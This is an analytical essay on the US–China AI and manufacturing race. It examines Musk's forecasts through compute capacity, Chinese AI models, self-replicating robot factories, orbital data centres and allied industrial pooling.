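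Beijing is ambivalent about buying foreign chips, since its officials want Chinese companies to support Chinese chipmakers. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January that foreign restrictions had sped up domestic innovation. investingLive, which reported his remarks, also cited a Morgan Stanley finding that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips had risen sharply. But self-sufficiency measures the domestic share of the chips China buys, so it rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

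### Who has the computing power

The United States had about 75% of the computing power in a worldwide sample of AI supercomputers in early 2025 and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and others. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their machines, so these shares are rough. The shares are also based on where the machines are located, so Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere count for the host country.

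Single sites are easier to compare. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, that would provide the same computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States. The Colossus 2 total in the table is calculated from that percentage.

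| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.16 million |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,220 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do about two fifths as much work with each unit of electricity. This removes most of China's advantage in premise 1. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States but, with these chips, needs about 2.5 times as much for the same computing. If both countries gave AI the same share of their electricity, they would have about the same computing capacity. Newer Huawei chips should be more efficient than the ones at Horinger, but Nvidia's are improving too.

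Horinger is about as powerful as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, fewer than xAI's earlier Memphis site, Colossus 1, had in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

Chinese electricity figures also suggest that power isn't what holds China back. Internet data services used 89 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, only 1.0% of the national total, according to the 国家能源局. The agency's announcement doesn't define the category, but it appears to cover companies whose main business is handling data and to leave out data centres that belong to telephone companies, banks or government offices. The omissions must be large, because the category's growth rate implies that it used about 63 TWh in the first ten months of 2025, while the IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025)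 that all Chinese data centres used about 100 TWh in 2024. Much of the data centres' electricity runs websites and payments unrelated to AI.

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 1% of China's electricity in 2024 and about 4% of America's. China already has enough power stations to run several times as many AI chips as it does now, but it lacks the chips. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, made a similar point less directly in January when he said that Musk's view reflected the constraints Musk faces in the United States.

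### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers have done well with perhaps a fifth of America's computing power. Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to an article republished by Webull. The two countries had traded the lead since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led China's best by 2.7%.

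That percentage needs some translation. The index takes it from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and choose the one they like better. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and the top models had about 1,500 points, so 2.7% is about 40 points. A lead of d points means that people prefer the leader's answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which comes to about 56% for 40 points. In ordinary conversation, then, most people would hardly notice the difference. But voters on a website rarely set tasks that take a professional all day, and that is where extra computing power helps most. The comparison is also nine months old. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. The leading American companies also had stronger models that they hadn't released.

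Chinese developers have been less optimistic than Stanford. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more of theirs to research. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, warned that the gap might be growing. Both men had reason to ask for more chips, but they also had investors to impress, which makes their admissions more credible.

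Chinese companies are moving some of their AI work to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Training a leading model is harder than running one, because tens of thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible. It also examined leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, compared Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's GB300.

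Scarcity has led Chinese companies to concentrate on cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. They publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes this as a different kind of competition, in which China tries to get its AI used as widely as possible. The strategy could work. If most of the world's companies ran Chinese models because they were free, China would dominate AI by output, while America kept the technical lead, the chips that others cannot replace and most of the money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times as much as into Chinese AI. The Chinese figure leaves out state funding, which is large but surely not enough to close the gap.

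The history of Musk's company xAI shows that computing power doesn't automatically produce the best model. Musk told Patel that ideas pass between AI companies within about six months, so the company that scales up its hardware fastest will lead, and he thought that would most likely be xAI. xAI did build the largest data centres, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

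### Musk's forecasts about the AI race

| Date | Where he said it | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | America probably wins for the next few years, then whoever controls the chip factories |
| January 2026 | Moonshots | China far exceeds the rest of the world in AI compute |
| February 2026 | Patel and Collison's interview | China dominates unless America has breakthroughs |
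| July 2026 | The Economist | A good chance that Chinese companies lead at some point |
| September 2026 | Chinese state television | China closes its computing gap in two to three years |

Musk had not recently become more hopeful about America when his remark circulated again in September 2026. The remark dates from March 2025. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Reveals Key For U.S. To Win AI Race Vs. China* reported it at the time, ITC.ua (2025) carried the same quotation on 20 March 2025, and the interview premiered on 17 March, according to The Singju Post. Musk also noted in the interview that Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion would cut the rest of the world off from them.

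Over the following year he came to rate China's chances more highly, and the reason he gave changed from chip factories to electricity. By January he was treating chips as a minor problem that China would "figure out". In a post on X he described Google as winning the race in the West, China on Earth and SpaceX in space.

He has also given up part of premise 1. In February he expected China's electricity output to pass three times the American level this year. But in September he told Chinese television that China's electricity use would rise to three or four times America's if the average Chinese person used as much as the average American.

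The Economist found Musk much less worried about Chinese AI companies than other American AI executives, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He proposed that leading American and Chinese companies spend a week or two inspecting each other's new models before release, and in September he suggested a joint working group on AI safety.

The timing in Musk's February forecast weakens his warning. He told Patel that electricity would be the limit for the next year or so and that chips would be the limit in three or four years, which is also when he expected compelling Chinese chips. On that schedule, China will lack the chips to use its surplus electricity while America is short of power. By the time China has them, chips will be the limit again and spare electricity will matter less. China's surplus gives it an advantage only if the American shortage lasts longer than Musk expects or Chinese chips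 arrive sooner.

He now expects them sooner. But if Epoch AI is right, Huawei will still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. To catch up by 2030, it would have to increase its output over those two years by a factor 100 times as large as Nvidia's.

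## Robots that build robots, computing in orbit and other ways out

Premise 5 is that only breakthroughs, chiefly robots that build more robots, can stop China from dominating. Such a loop is possible in principle, but no factory is close to running one, and it could easily start sooner in China. Musk's other hope, computing in orbit, would help the United States mainly in AI, where it is already ahead. He also overlooks cooperation with allies, which needs no breakthrough and already helps to keep China short of AI chips.

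### How the loop would work

Output from an ordinary factory follows Musk's S-curve, levelling off once every machine and worker is busy. In a robot-building loop, some of the finished robots go to work making parts, assembling robots and building the next factory, so the ceiling keeps rising. If each robot adds b new robots in a year and a share d of the robots wears out, the number of robots multiplies every year by

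1 + b − d.

If ten robots build ten more in a year and two wear out, eighteen remain. The number can keep growing at that rate for as long as there are enough parts, metal and power.

The loop needs robots that can do nearly all the work. If robots do a share s of the work in a factory, the same number of people can produce 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much. Musk's guess of 10% to 20% for the third version of Optimus would mean a one-time rise in output of 11% to 25%. At 95%, output would be 20 times as high. Binder (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* to argue that a few tasks only people can do would not hold back growth for long. That is true of robots that can do 95% of the work, but Musk's guess is far lower.

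Musk also told Patel and Collison that the cost of Optimus would "drop very quickly" as Optimus robots build more of themselves, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. Final assembly costs too little for automating it to have that effect. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimated that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At American factory pay, that is $300 to $900 of labour per robot. Agility Robotics, an American maker, plans to employ 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year, or about $3,700 of labour per robot. If Optimus costs about $30,000 to build, eliminating assembly labour would save between 1% and 12%. For a bigger saving, robots would also have to make the motors and gears, refine the metal and build the factories.

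The same estimate weakens Musk's argument that America needs the loop because it has too few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that building those factories would take about 40,000 workers. Adding the largest estimate for operating staff brings the total to about 0.1% of employed Americans, not counting the people who make the parts.

### A factory where robots help to make robots

The best-known attempt at such a factory is UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, which started production on 12 September 2026. It can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTECH's own humanoids work there alongside people, stacking, loading and carrying materials.

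For final assembly, the plant uses robot arms designed to work beside people, power-assisted lifting devices, driverless carts and rotating workbenches, according to 曹's *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026). So the humanoids do warehouse work, which people with trolleys could presumably do instead. This is a useful trial of humanoids in a real factory, but it is far from humanoids building more humanoids.

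Weak demand also limits the plant. At one robot every ten minutes, the line can build 10,000 in about 1,670 hours, which is less than a year of single daily shifts. UBTECH could make several times as many by running it at night, but the company sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. Until robots are useful enough for more companies to buy them, faster production would only add to unsold stock.

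### Patel's objection as a formula

Patel's objection was that the country with the most manufacturing strength will build the most humanoids and so get the benefits of the loop first. For America to catch up, its robot production has to grow faster than China's. If China makes k times as many robots a year, and yearly output multiplies by g(US) in America and g(China) in China, America catches up after

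ln k ÷ ln(g(US) ÷ g(China))

years, and never if its growth is no faster. The table gives the result for two starting ratios. Nine is roughly China's lead in installing industrial robots. Nineteen follows from IDC's estimate that Chinese companies make 95% of humanoids, if all the others count as American. The growth rates are illustrative.

| US output each year | Chinese output each year | Years to catch up, k = 9 | Years to catch up, k = 19 |
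|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| × 2 | × 1.8 | 21 | 28 |
| × 4 | × 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| × 6 | × 4 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| × 2 | × 2 | never | never |

The fourth row is closest to China's current growth, since the world humanoid market roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026 and nearly all of it is Chinese. At that rate, an American industry that doubled every year would fall further behind. The United States would take longer to catch up in the number of robots at work than in yearly production, by about two years in the first row, because China would have built up a larger stock by then.

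Musk's noncommittal reply to Patel was fair, if incomplete, because the formula doesn't determine which country will grow faster. Software is the best reason to expect faster American growth. More customers will buy a robot that can do twice as many jobs, and American companies have the better AI models. High American wages should help too, although they have not led American factories to buy more industrial robots per worker than Chinese factories do.

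Construction speed favours China. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose each round of building doubles capacity and takes 8 months in China and 24 in America. Chinese output would multiply by 2.8 every year and American output by 1.4, so the ratio of Chinese to American output would double annually. American companies could avoid much of the delay by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. That could equalise the growth rates, but China would keep its lead.

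### Gears, magnets and power

Robots that build robots can multiply only as fast as the supply of their scarcest part allows. For humanoids, that part is probably the precision reducer, the gearbox between a motor and a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other customers bought any. Reducers don't have to be made nearly as precisely as chips, so suppliers could expand output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged.

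Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. For comparison, American fighter-plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it, and the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Their forecast mostly leaves out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Musk's "hundreds of millions" a year is at least twenty times the top of their plausible range.

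Robots that build robots would still need magnets, which leads back to premise 2. Estimates commonly put the rare-earth magnets in a humanoid at two to four kilograms. Making a hundred million robots a year would therefore take 200,000 to 400,000 tons, roughly the world's current output, and China produces about nine tenths of that output. Robots would also need repairs. If their hands last only a year, much of the work at a factory making a million robots annually will soon be replacing hands.

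### Would an automated economy double every year?

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the best case for explosive growth. He assumes that AI can already do any work a person can, including operating machinery. He used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together without shortages.

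He found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and because a new factory is useless without workers. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

But Binder expects a slow start. Total production would take several years to double, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. He also writes that current AI is not close to doing everything people can. His model supports Musk's belief that a loop could eventually outweigh a difference in population, but not that the loop would close "pretty quickly".

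In the model, America could still win by starting early enough. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a fourfold lead in production, as Binder points out. Cancelling a k-fold Chinese lead takes a head start of ln k ÷ ln 2 years. Chinese factories now produce between 1.6 and 3 times as much as American ones, so America would have to start 8 to 19 months earlier. That is conceivable, because the best Chinese AI models are some months behind. But a head start would help less during the slow early years, and Chinese companies could shorten it by copying American methods.

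Davidson and MacAskill discuss the opposite possibility in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, where an authoritarian country might lose the race to human-level AI but still win industrial dominance. In the first of their three phases, AI directs human workers. Machines build more machines without people only later. China has about eight times as many factory workers as the United States and many more suppliers, so it would probably gain more from the first phase, even with slightly worse AI.

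### A million tons a year

Musk wants to put AI computing in orbit to escape the shortage of power on the ground. He plans to launch a million tons of satellites a year, each ton supplying 100 kilowatts for computing. That would add 100 GW a year, equal to a fifth of average American electricity use. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would need to make 10,000 flights a year carrying 100 tons each, or one flight every 53 minutes. Musk said that 20 or 30 ships might be enough if each flew about every 30 hours. It would take about 34, but getting any rocket of that size to fly again within 30 hours is harder than building the extra ships. In February he said Starship still lacked a heat shield that could survive re-entry without a lot of work before the next flight.

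Musk is about right that a solar panel produces five times as much power in space as on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere is about 36% stronger than the level manufacturers use to rate panels, and a satellite in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight. A panel at a good American site averages about a quarter of its rated output, so one in orbit would produce 1.36 ÷ 0.25, or about 5.4 times as much. Mowshowitz objected on his blog, thezvi, that somebody has to put all the equipment in space.

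The saving is small because energy makes up only 10% to 15% of a data centre's cost. If a data centre with its chips costs roughly $40,000 per kilowatt over its life, free energy would save $4,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt. At 100 kilowatts per ton, each kilowatt requires ten kilograms of satellite, so a launch price of $400 to $600 per kilogram would use up the whole saving. A fully loaded Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket before Starship, costs about $1,500 per kilogram. The satellite's panels and radiators add to the cost.

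Launch prices may well fall below $400, since Starship is meant to be fully reusable. But in the four independent cost models that Canales (2026) reviews in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, computing in orbit currently costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground. Musk's better argument is that companies could still buy computing in orbit if they can't get power on Earth at any reasonable price.

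### Heat, radiation and repair

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator with two exposed faces gives off

2 × ε × σ × area × T⁴

watts, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε, about 0.9 for a good surface, measures how well it radiates. At 57°C, or 330 kelvin, 100 kilowatts needs about 83 square metres of radiator, ignoring any heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. If the radiator and its coolant weigh five kilograms per square metre, they take up more than 400 kilograms of each ton, leaving less than 600 for the panels, the chips and everything else. Running the radiator at 80°C would make it about a quarter smaller, but the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, and hot chips fail sooner. Cooling is therefore a serious limit on weight, though not a physical impossibility.

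Radiation may be less of a problem than it sounds. In 2025, Google fired protons at one of its AI chips. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities only at almost three times the dose Google expected over a five-year mission.

Broken chips are hard to replace in orbit. Musk said most faults appear early, so SpaceX can run the chips on the ground first and launch the ones that survive. Chips could still fail later. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. But thousands of chips depend on one another during training, and Musk expects most AI in orbit to answer users' questions instead. A satellite doing that can keep working after losing a few chips.

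### Starmind and the 36-month forecast

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that this was the first American authorisation for a constellation of data centres in space and that the FCC is still reviewing proposals from other companies. The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Six days after the FCC granted the licence, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it had designed with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

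The licence commits SpaceX to very little. Canales notes that it requires only one satellite by November 2033 and no financial bond. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX intends to put nearly all of them higher. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but these points concern the licence's published terms.

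Launches are a more immediate limit. Starship has reached orbit twice, and regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year across three sites. At 100 tons a flight and 100 kilowatts a ton, these launches could carry about 1.5 GW of computing a year, roughly one and a half times the IT power of Colossus 2. SpaceX's stock-market filing says 100 GW a year will take thousands of launches.

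SpaceX has competitors. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027, and estimated that computing in orbit could become competitive if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. The Chinese company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network in May 2025. Those satellites mainly process data collected in space, which is much easier than replacing a data centre on the ground.

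Musk's forecast that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months runs until February 2029. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reported that computing satellites could arrive by 2027, so SpaceX may have working examples well before the deadline. But they are very unlikely to be cheaper than data centres on the ground by 2029. Starship would have to go from two orbital flights to frequent, cheap and fully reusable service in a little over two years, and the satellites would have to work almost as well as planned.

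Even complete success would leave America short of chips. Patel put the world's entire AI computing capacity at 20 to 25 GW in February, so adding 100 GW a year would take at least four times as many chips each year as the world then had. Musk agreed chips would then be the limit and proposed building an enormous chip factory, the TeraFab. He also said a new chip factory takes about five years to reach high output.

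### What would count as a breakthrough?

Musk never defined a breakthrough, but his argument implies that it would have to make American production grow faster than Chinese production and be something Chinese companies could not copy for several years. Invention alone is not enough. Americans made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and did much of the early work on lithium-ion batteries, but China now makes most of the world's solar cells and lithium-ion batteries.

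Musk's own company, SpaceX, has produced one of the best examples of a lasting breakthrough. It first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and Chinese companies had not managed it ten years later. The technology was hard to copy because SpaceX kept its know-how in-house and improved it with every flight. If computing in orbit becomes worthwhile, that lead in rockets could give America control of an input that others cannot replace, but it would do almost nothing for American cars or robots.

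A capable humanoid robot would meet the standard less easily. Its software might stay secret, but anyone who bought one could take the body apart, and China already has suppliers for most of the parts. A better way to make robots would be a more lasting breakthrough than a better robot. Musk seems to understand this, judging by the new gear-making methods he described in December.

### Pooling production with allies

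Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations do not share Musk's doubt that government can do much. They want America and its partners to pool their industry, technology and military power, an approach they call "allied scale".

Doshi, in *Balancing a Bigger China*, accepts much of Musk's diagnosis. He writes that the larger of two industrial countries with similar productivity tends to win in the end, and compares America with Britain, whose share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910. But he calculates that a coalition of the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and several others would have about half of world manufacturing, compared with a third for China, and more than twice China's GDP at purchasing-power parity. On these figures, premise 3 fails because America doesn't have to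 rely only on its own workers to win.

One of Doshi's proposals is for Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders to help rebuild the US Navy. He says they are two to three times as productive as American shipbuilders. Members would also share a tariff wall against Chinese overproduction and respond together when China puts economic pressure on one of them.

The AI chip industry already works much like this, with Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. This arrangement and export controls have held China back more than anything Musk proposes. Humanoid robots offer a similar opportunity, because Japanese companies are among the established makers of precision reducers. Chinese manufacturers are undercutting them, so the opportunity may not last.

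The strongest objection is that the coalition doesn't exist. Doshi himself called its advantage "entirely theoretical" at a Stanford conference in 2026, according to SCCEI, the university's centre on China's economy. President Trump has raised tariffs on allies, threatened to seize territory from one of them and at times taxed Indian goods more heavily than Chinese ones. USCNPM, a website on US–China relations, published an essay calling Campbell and Doshi's original article "completely anachronistic". Doshi replies that alliances recovered from the Vietnam and Iraq wars, and that Vice President JD Vance called for a trading bloc of allies in February 2026. He is probably right that the damage can be repaired, but a South Korean company deciding where to build a robot-parts factory also has to consider how future American presidents might treat allies.

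Allies also compete with one another. A German carmaker that buys cheap Chinese batteries can undercut an American one that doesn't, so each ally has a reason to let the others bear the cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers. This problem is easier to manage in chipmaking, where a few companies control the crucial machines, than in carmaking, where dozens of companies want the cheapest parts.

### Building faster at home

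Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, argued in *Breakneck* (2025) that engineers run China and build too readily, while lawyers run America and are too good at stopping things. He wants Americans to relearn how to build and regain the practical knowledge that comes only from making things. His argument fits the evidence on construction times. In the earlier example, cutting each round of factory building from 24 months to 12 would raise yearly growth from 41% to 100% without any new technology.

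The best argument against copying Chinese speed is that it comes partly from the state's power to ignore people who object. Wang's book acknowledges this and describes the suffering that the one-child policy and the zero-Covid lockdowns caused. Americans who sue to stop a data centre near their homes are using a right that most Chinese people don't have in practice. But the United States can build faster without abolishing that right. Texas already connects power plants faster than most states under the same constitution, and a deadline for permit decisions can shorten the wait without determining the outcome.

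Building faster would help America most with refineries, power plants and parts factories, where it mainly needs a second source of supply. It would help much less in a contest over who makes the most cars, and it would not give America China's scale.

### Will China's own problems limit it?

A few years ago, many American analysts stopped expecting China to overtake the United States and began writing about Chinese stagnation. Foreign Affairs' *Why America Shouldn't Underestimate Chinese Power* (2025) attributes the change to disappointing growth after the pandemic, an ageing population and a foreign policy that had alienated much of the world. Michael Beckley and Hal Brands had argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's power was near its peak. If they are right, America could avoid Chinese dominance mainly by waiting, without a breakthrough.

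Doshi lists real problems in China: debt of about 300% of GDP, strained local governments, stalled productivity and private companies still recovering from official crackdowns. In *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, Ratner (2026) thinks Washington should do more to exploit the anxieties of China's leaders. Japan is an encouraging precedent for this view. In the 1980s many Americans expected it to dominate their industries, but its economy stagnated after a property crash.

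Japan, however, had only about half of America's population, while China has four times America's. Doshi mainly replies that China can become a stronger rival even if its economy slows. He expects the population decline to have little effect for 10 to 15 years, and notes that after the housing crash the state redirected lending from property to industry. Much of that money is wasted, but some of it builds competitive factories.

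Evidence from the car industry supports him, since Chinese carmakers responded to falling sales at home by exporting more. A weak Chinese economy can therefore make Musk's "massive flood" larger for at least a few years, but not indefinitely, because other countries have to be willing to buy the goods. China already makes about a third of the world's manufactured goods, and every further gain takes sales from factories in other countries. Brazil and the European Union have raised barriers to Chinese cars. If more countries do the same, Chinese companies will have to sell more at home, where customers are spending less and price wars have already cut profits.
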